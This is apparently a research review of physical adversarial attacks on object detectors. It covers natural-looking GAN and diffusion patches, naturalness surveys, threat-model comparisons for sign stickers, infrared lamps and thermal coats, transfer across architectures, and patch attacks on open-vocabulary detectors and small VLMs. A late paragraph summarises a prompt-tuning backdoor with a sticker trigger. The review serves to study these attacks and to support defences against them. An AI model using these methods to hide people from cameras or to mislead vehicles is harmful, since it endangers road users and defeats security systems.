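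In the physical test, two people stood about two metres from the camera, one in an ordinary shirt and the other in a T-shirt with a patch designed on YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt every time. It found the person wearing the patch 24% to 38% of the time in three indoor settings and 43% to 44% of the time in two outdoor ones. No one wore a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog for comparison, so the test does not show how much the optimisation contributed.

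The basic method needs the detector's gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, 2023) also searches among a GAN's images but without gradients, which makes the attack black-box. A short latent vector should help, since an attacker working by trial and error has far fewer numbers to adjust than with free pixels.

### Why a natural look costs strength

If $N$ is the set of natural-looking patches and $P$ the set of all patches, $N$ is part of $P$, so

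$$\min_{p \in N} L(p) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in P} L(p)$$

The best natural-looking patch can't be more effective than the best patch of any kind, because natural-looking patches are a subset of all patches. This doesn't establish how large the gap is, but Hu and colleagues, who call the trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength inevitable, give a reason to expect a substantial one. Detectors train on huge numbers of photographs and learn to ignore the variations that occur in them, and a more natural patch is closer to what the detector has learned to ignore.

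In a test, ten people ranked five patches by how natural they looked. Each patch had a different limit on its latent vector. The less natural a patch looked, the better it worked.

The restriction also makes it harder to prepare a patch for real conditions. On unaltered test images, the YOLOv4-tiny patch lowered the detector's average precision (AP) from 100 to 8.67. When the researchers added rotation, shifts, creases, blur and other distortions to the test, AP rose to 63.4. Including all the distortions in the optimisation, which is the standard remedy, lowered it only to 60.4. With a plain grey patch and no distortions, AP was 64.7. Hu and colleagues suspect that the GAN may be unable to generate an image that works under all the distortions.

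The inequality compares the best possible patches, but no search is sure to find them, so a good search among natural pictures can beat a poor search among all pictures. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) reports that TnT, an attack on classifiers that searches among generated flowers, had up to three times the success rate of LaVAN, an older patch attack that doesn't require a natural look.

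### Have diffusion models removed the cost?

Newer attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a picture that fits a text description. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, describe theirs as the first such attack on detectors. It starts from a generated picture. In each round, the program adds noise to about the halfway level, and the model removes it in a few steps, guided by the same description. The program then pastes the result onto photographs of pedestrians and uses the detector's gradients to adjust the picture. The added noise widens the search, while the description keeps the picture recognisable. The researchers claim better-looking patches but only "acceptable" attack performance.

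*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that earlier attacks are weaker because the attacker fixes the subject in advance, and claims that its own method produces attacks that are both natural-looking and strong. The method starts with the description "A high quality image of a dog". The image-generating model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the attack changes the numbers for "dog", so the subject can drift towards a bird or something else. It alternates this with changes to the initial noise, which vary the picture without changing the subject.

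Against YOLOv3, alternating between changing the noise and changing the word gave an AP of 22.9, compared with 56.5 for changing only the noise and 33.0 for changing only the word. The result also depends heavily on the subject. With larger patches and a fixed description, a dog gave an AP of 24 and a field of sunflowers 60. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving up control of the subject. AdvCam lets an attacker choose rust because it suits a road sign, whereas here the attacker has to accept whatever picture fools the detector.

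A patch designed on YOLOv2 lowered the detector's AP to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier method in the paper's results. However, all the earlier methods in those results also produce natural-looking patches, so only a comparison with an unconstrained patch can show whether a natural look still weakens the attack. Hu and colleagues tested an unconstrained patch, the 2019 one by Thys and colleagues, on the same dataset and six detectors. All the patches in the table below except the grey one were designed on YOLOv2. The figures are AP for people, with detections on clean images counted as correct.

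| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.66 | 74.17 | 67.52 | 66.52 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| GAN patch, 2021 | 12.06 | 43.50 | 32.12 | 50.56 | 24.89 | 52.54 |
| Diff-NAT, 2026 | 4.37 | 50.97 | 20.27 | 30.08 | 26.00 | 42.03 |
| Unconstrained patch, 2019 | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

The unconstrained 2019 patch did the most damage to all six detectors. On YOLOv2, the gap between it and natural-looking patches has shrunk from about ten points to two. On the other YOLO models, where the attacks relied on transfer, the gap is still between 11 and 29 points. Yan and colleagues beat the 2019 patch on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN by designing a separate patch for each detector, but the 2019 patch had never been optimised for those models.

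The Diff-NAT figures come from a different paper than the rest, so small gaps mean little. Most of the scores that Yan and colleagues give for the GAN patches match Hu and colleagues' table exactly, which suggests that the tests are comparable. The exception is the GAN patch designed on YOLOv4-tiny, for which Yan and colleagues give an AP of 23.70, while Hu and colleagues reported 8.67. By Hu and colleagues' figure, the 2021 patch was slightly stronger than Diff-NAT, which scored 9.64.

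The evidence for naturalness is also weaker for the YOLOv2 patch, which produced the headline number. Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to pick the four most natural of 16 patches. The Diff-NAT patch designed on YOLOv3, whose AP is 22.87, was picked most often, by 76% of participants. Judging by the published vote counts, between 27% and 38% picked the YOLOv2 patch, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. No patch in the study scored best on both attack strength and naturalness.

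In the physical tests, volunteers carried the printed patches in front of four detectors. The paper shows photographs in which the detectors miss people but gives no success rates.

### Measuring naturalness

Many researchers rely on their own judgement of whether an attack looks natural. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked at 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that claimed to be natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 ran no experiment to support the claim. Five asked people about naturalness, but in very different ways.

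The design of a survey affects how natural the patches in it seem. Hu and colleagues asked 24 people to vote for the patches that looked natural. Two of the GAN patches received votes from 67% and 75% of them, compared with 8% for one of the patches by Thys and colleagues. In a second survey, which included real photographs, everyone voted for a photograph of a real dog, while 63% voted for a GAN patch. The first survey alone would have made the GAN patches seem more convincing than they are. Yan and colleagues' survey had no real photographs, and since everyone had to choose four patches, some would have scored well even if they all looked odd.

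Li and colleagues built the PAN dataset as a common test. It contains simulated pictures of a car in seven versions: unaltered, painted with harmless decoration, or altered by one of five attacks, including AdvCam. Each version appears in 384 combinations of background, light, angle and distance. 126 people recruited on a university campus viewed the pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated them from 1 to 5 while a device tracked their gaze. Each picture received ratings from at least ten people.

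Unaltered cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness. The most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, and AdvCam scored lower. People accepted four images in five in AdvCam's own study, but the attack there blended a backpack with another backpack rather than putting a cartoon character on a car. When Li and colleagues replaced the character with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures they tried, AdvCam's rating rose by 6%.

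Viewing conditions had a larger effect, raising ratings by up to 35%. Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. Conditions could also change the ranking: UPC, one of the other attacks, looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam did better from some angles and at 10 metres. A researcher who tests a single view can therefore get a misleading result. People also gave lower ratings when their gaze stayed concentrated or rested on the car, which suggests that an unnatural pattern attracts attention.

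Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use similarity scores instead. These include structural similarity (SSIM) and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Both measure how far the altered image is from the original. This is suitable for faint digital changes, but adding convincing rust to a clean sign can change it a great deal and still look natural. On PAN, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS. On 504 photographs of real scenes, the correlations were 0.36 and −0.27, so LPIPS tended to give better scores to images that people found less natural. Li and colleagues advise against using either score for physical attacks, although they consider SSIM the best existing score if nothing else is available.

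The paper's own alternative, a network called DPA, learns from the human ratings and gaze data. It reached a correlation of 0.75 on PAN, but an existing method retrained on the same data reached 0.73, so most of the gain comes from the data. On the real photographs, DPA's correlation was only 0.43. It can help a researcher compare many versions of a pattern with little effort, but it can't yet replace human ratings.

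Human ratings don't measure suspicion directly either. Participants in these surveys knew they were judging how natural a picture looked, whereas a driver passing a stained sign has no reason to consider the question. A road worker who inspects the sign every month has much longer than 2.5 seconds to look and may remember that it was clean last time.

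## The threat models compared, and where evidence is missing

The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know, what the attacker must have access to and who might notice. The table compares ten cases. Its last column gives the most realistic test researchers have run for each: digital (on image files), simulated (in a rendered scene), staged (with real objects, but the researchers' own camera and model) or commercial (on a product people can buy).

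| Case | Goal | Knowledge of the model | What the attacker must control | Sensor | What a person nearby sees | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, whole image | Hide, invent or mislabel objects | White-box | The image after capture | Any camera | Faint noise on a screen | Digital |
| RP2 on classifiers | Mislabel a sign | White-box | The sign's surface | Ordinary camera | Graffiti-like stickers | Staged, from a moving car |
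| RP2 on detectors | Hide a sign | White-box, or a surrogate for cars on sale | The sign's surface | Ordinary camera | Stickers or a poster | Commercial, fooled one car |
| Person-hiding patch | Hide a person | White-box | A board held in front of the body | Ordinary camera | A garish board | Staged, no success rate |
| ACTIVE camouflage | Hide a car | One known detector, then transfer | The car's whole surface | Ordinary camera | Graffiti-like paint | Staged, with a scale model |
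| Insulated coat, 2026 | Hide a person | Known detectors, then transfer | Their own coat | Thermal camera | An ordinary coat | Staged, with eight people |
| Infrared lamps (ICSL) | Make a red light or vehicles appear | None | Lamps in the camera's view | Ordinary camera that records infrared | Lamps that look unlit to most people | Commercial, fooled a Tesla |
| Infrared squares, 2026 | Mislabel or hide a sign | Black-box, with scores | A lamp aimed at the sign | Ordinary camera without an infrared filter | A normal sign | Staged, at up to 30 km/h |
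| AdvCam | Mislabel an object | A known model of the same design | Part of the object or its surroundings | Ordinary camera | Wear or decoration | Staged, no success rate |
| GAN dog patch | Hide a person | White-box | Their own T-shirt | Ordinary camera | A picture of a dog | Staged, at about two metres |

### What the attacker must know and control

In eight of the ten cases, the attacker designs the pattern on a model they can inspect. The two exceptions use infrared light. The attacker needs only the model's scores to design the infrared squares, and needs no model for the infrared lamps because they imitate a traffic light or a car's rear lights. An attacker who knows a public model may not know the one inside a product. The lamps affected a Tesla, but most of the optimised sign patterns had no effect on the cars researchers tested.

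The person-hiding patch, the dog T-shirt, the insulated coat and ACTIVE change only the attacker's own clothes or car, so the attacker can prepare them in private. All four are hiding attacks, so they mostly threaten surveillance. Someone who attacks a road sign has to work beside a public road and puts other people's cars at risk.

The attacks that passers-by are least likely to notice all use infrared, but changing the sensor is a simple remedy for each, and the visible patterns have none as simple. A filter blocks the infrared light, and an ordinary camera captures the person in the insulated coat by day.

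Research has focused more on hiding objects than on making false ones appear. Of the 23 detector attacks that Nguyen and colleagues list, eleven can hide objects and three can create false ones. Only three of the 23 have a physical version, and all three hide objects. The survey concentrates on digital attacks by design, so its small number of physical attacks is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The emphasis on hiding fits poorly with the evidence from cars, where a system that remembers signs seems more vulnerable to false signs than to hidden ones.

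### Which attacks began with classifiers

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 65 practical attacks by form and task, with 24 under image classification and most of the rest under some kind of detection. The heading "traffic sign detection" is misleading because it includes RP2, AdvCam and an attack with shadows, all of which targeted classifiers.

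Whole-image gradient attacks, printed patches, sign stickers and AdvCam were all first used against classifiers. Vehicle camouflage was first used mainly against detectors, although much of its method first appeared in the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle". Thermal attacks were also first used against detectors. All five infrared entries in the list by Chattopadhyay and colleagues target person detection, so the list has no thermal attack on a classifier for comparison.

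Attacks first developed for classifiers needed a new loss before they worked on detectors. The original RP2 stickers hardly affected YOLO or Faster R-CNN, but a later version from the same group hid signs from both. AdvCam was never adapted in this way. PADetBench, a simulated benchmark by Lian and colleagues, includes AdvCam, but none of the sign attacks it tested had much effect on any detector.

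AdvCam has therefore been tested on a detector and failed, but only with a finished pattern. Lian and colleagues load patterns into the simulator as their designers made them, and don't optimise new ones for each detector. AdvCam's method might do better if the pattern were optimised with a detector's loss, as later rust-style patches suggest.

PADetBench includes no infrared attacks. Its simulator applies patterns as coloured textures, which suits paint and cloth but can't reproduce heat. The benchmark therefore can't show whether thermal attacks are stronger or weaker than camouflage.

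### Old detectors and new ones

Nguyen and colleagues found that researchers most often test attacks on SSD, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 to YOLOv4, all of which had appeared by 2020. Only five of the 23 attacks they examined target any anchor-free detector, the group that includes DETR. Two studies from 2026, one on aerial patches and one on Diff-NAT, still rely on YOLOv3 or YOLOv2 for important results. Researchers keep using these older detectors partly because it is easiest to compare a new patch with earlier ones on the same detector.

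There are plenty of exceptions. Bayer and colleagues attacked YOLOv10, the infrared squares hid signs from YOLOv8, and the insulated-coat study used YOLOv9 and YOLO11.

The choice matters because detectors that resist patterns designed against older models can still be vulnerable to new ones. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, ran eleven recent models on photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts designed against older detectors. Every model found the wearer in at least 95% of the photographs. They then pasted new patches, each designed using the model under attack, onto the same photographs, and YOLO11s and YOLO26s missed the person every time.

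The test used only 41 photographs, and old patterns don't always fail. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues still roughly halved YOLO11's score in the digital *AntiStyler* comparison. This difference may arise because a flat digital patch is easier for the attacker than a printed shirt with folds.

YOLO26 dropped NMS, the step that removes duplicate detections, but this didn't make YOLO26s safe. On the full set of 331 test images, the new patches succeeded against it 65% of the time, compared with 78% against YOLO11s, which uses NMS. The two models also differ in other ways, so it is impossible to tell from them whether dropping NMS helped or hurt.

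### Transfer between architectures

Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer is a poor predictor of how well physical attacks transfer. The evidence supports only parts of the common view that attacks transfer poorly between the two types, with 3D camouflage as the exception.

ACTIVE, designed on YOLOv3 alone, is the main evidence for camouflage. Since a random pattern also makes a car harder to detect, the table shows how much of the precision that survives a random pattern ACTIVE then removes:

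| Detector | Type | AP with a random pattern | AP with ACTIVE | Share of the remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used for the design) | Convolutional | 66.9 | 22.6 | 66% |
| YOLOv7 | Convolutional | 85.7 | 41.6 | 51% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | Convolutional | 69.6 | 30.4 | 56% |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 47.8 | 14.7 | 69% |
| PVT | Transformer | 78.4 | 51.5 | 34% |

ACTIVE transferred to both transformers, but one was the most affected detector and the other the least. ACTIVE's advantage over a random pattern also shrank in the harder conditions of PADetBench, where the random pattern did most of the damage that ACTIVE did to the original DETR.

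The two patches from *T-SEA* did much more damage to DETR, a transformer, than to YOLO11, a recent convolutional detector. Heat patterns have the weakest record against transformers. HotCold Block almost never hid people from DETR, and the insulated coat rarely worked on the transformer DINO until the coat's designers optimised it on three detectors at once.

The digital experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone is not enough for a pattern designed on one detector to work well on another. Four of their seven detectors use ResNet-50 as the backbone. A pattern designed on one of these, Faster R-CNN, lowered RetinaNet's mAP by 19%, but lowered DETR's by only 7.4% and that of FCOS, an anchor-free detector, by only 6.6%.

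Even those figures overstate the transfer, because random noise of the same maximum size also lowers mAP. Noise lowered mAP by 5.8% for RetinaNet, 5.5% for DETR and 4.4% for FCOS. The attack, averaged over all the surrogates, lowered it by 11.1%, 7.9% and 6.6%. More than half of the apparent transfer could therefore be an effect that any disturbance of that size would have. The comparison is approximate, since the researchers measured noise on 5,000 images and these transfers on 500.

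An attacker who can query the target may not need transfer. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) introduces PatchBandit, which uses only a detector's scores and a fixed number of queries. It tries different positions for the patch and favours those that have worked best so far. It estimates how to change the colours by scoring small random variations, and enlarges the patch according to the attack's progress. In one physical example, a printed patch changed YOLO's top prediction from "bicycle", with a confidence of 0.95, to "motorbike", with 0.36. This is a single success, and the attack still needs scores that a car or security camera seldom exposes.

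### Detectors that take instructions in words

Grounding DINO and GLIP are open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects the user names in words. Vision-language models (VLMs) can do the same by writing out box coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues found that whole-image patterns had little effect on Grounding DINO and GLIP, but most of those patterns came from other models. Liang and colleagues gave the attacker each model's weights and got very different results.

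One study compared three ordinary detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five VLMs small enough to run on a device such as a robot. Each model had its own square patch, which was pasted over the middle of the person and was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. The optimisation lowered the highest "person" confidence in ordinary detectors, the match between each region and the word "person" in open-vocabulary detectors, and the probability of the token that begins a box in VLMs. The patches designed on VLMs contained shapes that resemble text.

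To allow for the part of the body that a patch covers, the researchers first pasted a plain grey square in the same place. They then counted only the set $G$ of images in which the model still found the person:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

Here cASR is the conditional attack success rate, and $f_i$ is 1 if the adversarial patch makes the model fail on image $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model finds the person in all 100 clean images and in 80 with the grey square. The adversarial patch makes it miss the person in 60 images, including the 20 where the grey square alone did so. The ordinary success rate is 60%, and subtracting the grey square's effect gives 40%. The conditional rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

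The table gives this rate for the 331 test images and splits it into three kinds of failure. The last column is for 999 street scenes that were not used to design the patches. These scenes come from Waymo, a self-driving car company.

| Model | Type | Success rate | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | Success rate, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Ordinary | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 86.1% |
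| YOLO26s | Ordinary | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Ordinary | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.1% |
| Grounding DINO, base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
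| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Grounding DINO resisted transferred patterns but not a patch designed on it. The two studies limit the attacker in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but resistance to transferred patterns clearly doesn't establish general robustness. The use of language doesn't explain the differences either, since YOLO-World and Grounding DINO both match regions to words and gave very different results. For ordinary image noise, *Robust Onion* (2026) attributes the robustness of open-vocabulary detectors mainly to the part that processes the image, and finds that the text helps little once noise has damaged the visual features.

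The attack's low success rates on the last three VLMs may be due more to its poor fit with those models than to their robustness. InternVL3 and PaliGemma mostly stopped producing boxes, presumably because a single token controls whether they start one. The last three write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produced a box. An attack that pushed the coordinates away from the person might work better against them.

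Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot that acts on the box gets no sign that anything is wrong. That is true if the robot has to reach or avoid the person. In a burglar alarm, a missing box is worse, because a misplaced one still sets off the alarm. The test also counts a box as a failure if its overlap with the true one is below 0.5, so a box around only the person's head and shoulders would count as a successful attack.

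They also report that on street scenes, VLMs that had mostly produced no box tended to misplace it instead. This holds clearly for InternVL3, where missing boxes fell from 57% to 5% and boxes elsewhere rose from 1% to 30%. However, InternVL3's figures are based on only 305 of the 999 images, because it failed on the rest even with the grey square. For PaliGemma, missing boxes were still the most common failure.

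All of these patches were digital, so printed patches have not yet been tested on a VLM in this framework. There is even less evidence for the other families. PADetBench has the widest tests of camouflage, but none of its 48 detectors is open-vocabulary. The main physical tests on thermal cameras used YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

In a separate line of work, the attacker compromises these detectors before anyone uses them. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), the attacker tampers with prompt tuning, which adapts a model by training only a small set of added values. The detector then works normally until a chosen sticker appears, when it mislabels or misses the object. The paper reports high success rates on Grounding DINO and GLIP. This attack requires a much stronger threat model than an ordinary patch attack because the attacker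 must first change the model, although a sticker on an ambulance might look the same in either case.

### Several sensors and slowed detectors

Each case in the opening table targets one kind of camera. Nguyen and colleagues call for more research on systems that combine cameras with lidar or depth data, and on video, where an attacker could disrupt the motion cues a detector relies on. Existing work on several sensors within the four families mostly combines visible and infrared cameras, as *CDUPatch* and *MEC-Patch* do. Outside these families, researchers have made 3D-printed objects that mislead a camera and a lidar together.

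Only one of the 23 attacks in the survey slows a detector down, the digital attack that overloads NMS with false boxes. Projected light can cause a similar overload in a real scene, but it belongs to none of the four families.

The harm from a slowdown depends on what the detector is used for. Nguyen and colleagues cite a minimum of 10 frames per second for monitoring traffic and 2 to 3 for monitoring people on foot. A detector that normally runs at 30 frames per second could therefore slow to 6 and still be fast enough to monitor people on foot, but not traffic. A success rate for such an attack means little without the frame rate the system needs.

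### How many attacks others can rerun

Nguyen and colleagues mark 12 of the 23 attacks as open source but could rerun only five. They rewrote one of these, TOG, for another software library and used a library's version of another, DPatch, so only three ran from the original code. They left out the others because the code was outdated or the instructions were incomplete, and contacting the original researchers didn't fill the gaps. None of the three physical attacks is marked as open source, although other groups have rerun the attack by Thys and colleagues several times, so the marks may also be incomplete.

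Public code is therefore a weak guarantee that anyone can check a result. Rewriting an attack also adds uncertainty, as with TOG's much weaker results in the rerun. Checking the rebuilt attack on known models first reduces that uncertainty, and the study that tested road signs on commercial cars did this.

DPatch performed weakly in a rerun limited to ten queries. The rerun was fair, and its result is good evidence that DPatch fails when queries are scarce. But it would be misleading to apply that result to an attacker who has downloaded the model and can run it overnight, because the rerun didn't test that case.

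Printed patches are the most replicated physical family, since two large comparisons of defences also reran many attacks. For camouflage, PADetBench closely matched the ACTIVE results under similar conditions, though both used the same simulator. Rival groups who reran thermal attacks usually got much weaker results, often after changing the detector or the target.

PADetBench's public code and images make further checks easier. But Lian and colleagues chose attacks partly because other researchers could reproduce them, so the benchmark can't show how common irreproducible attacks are. It also tests each design's finished pattern, not whether another group could produce an equally effective one from the published method.
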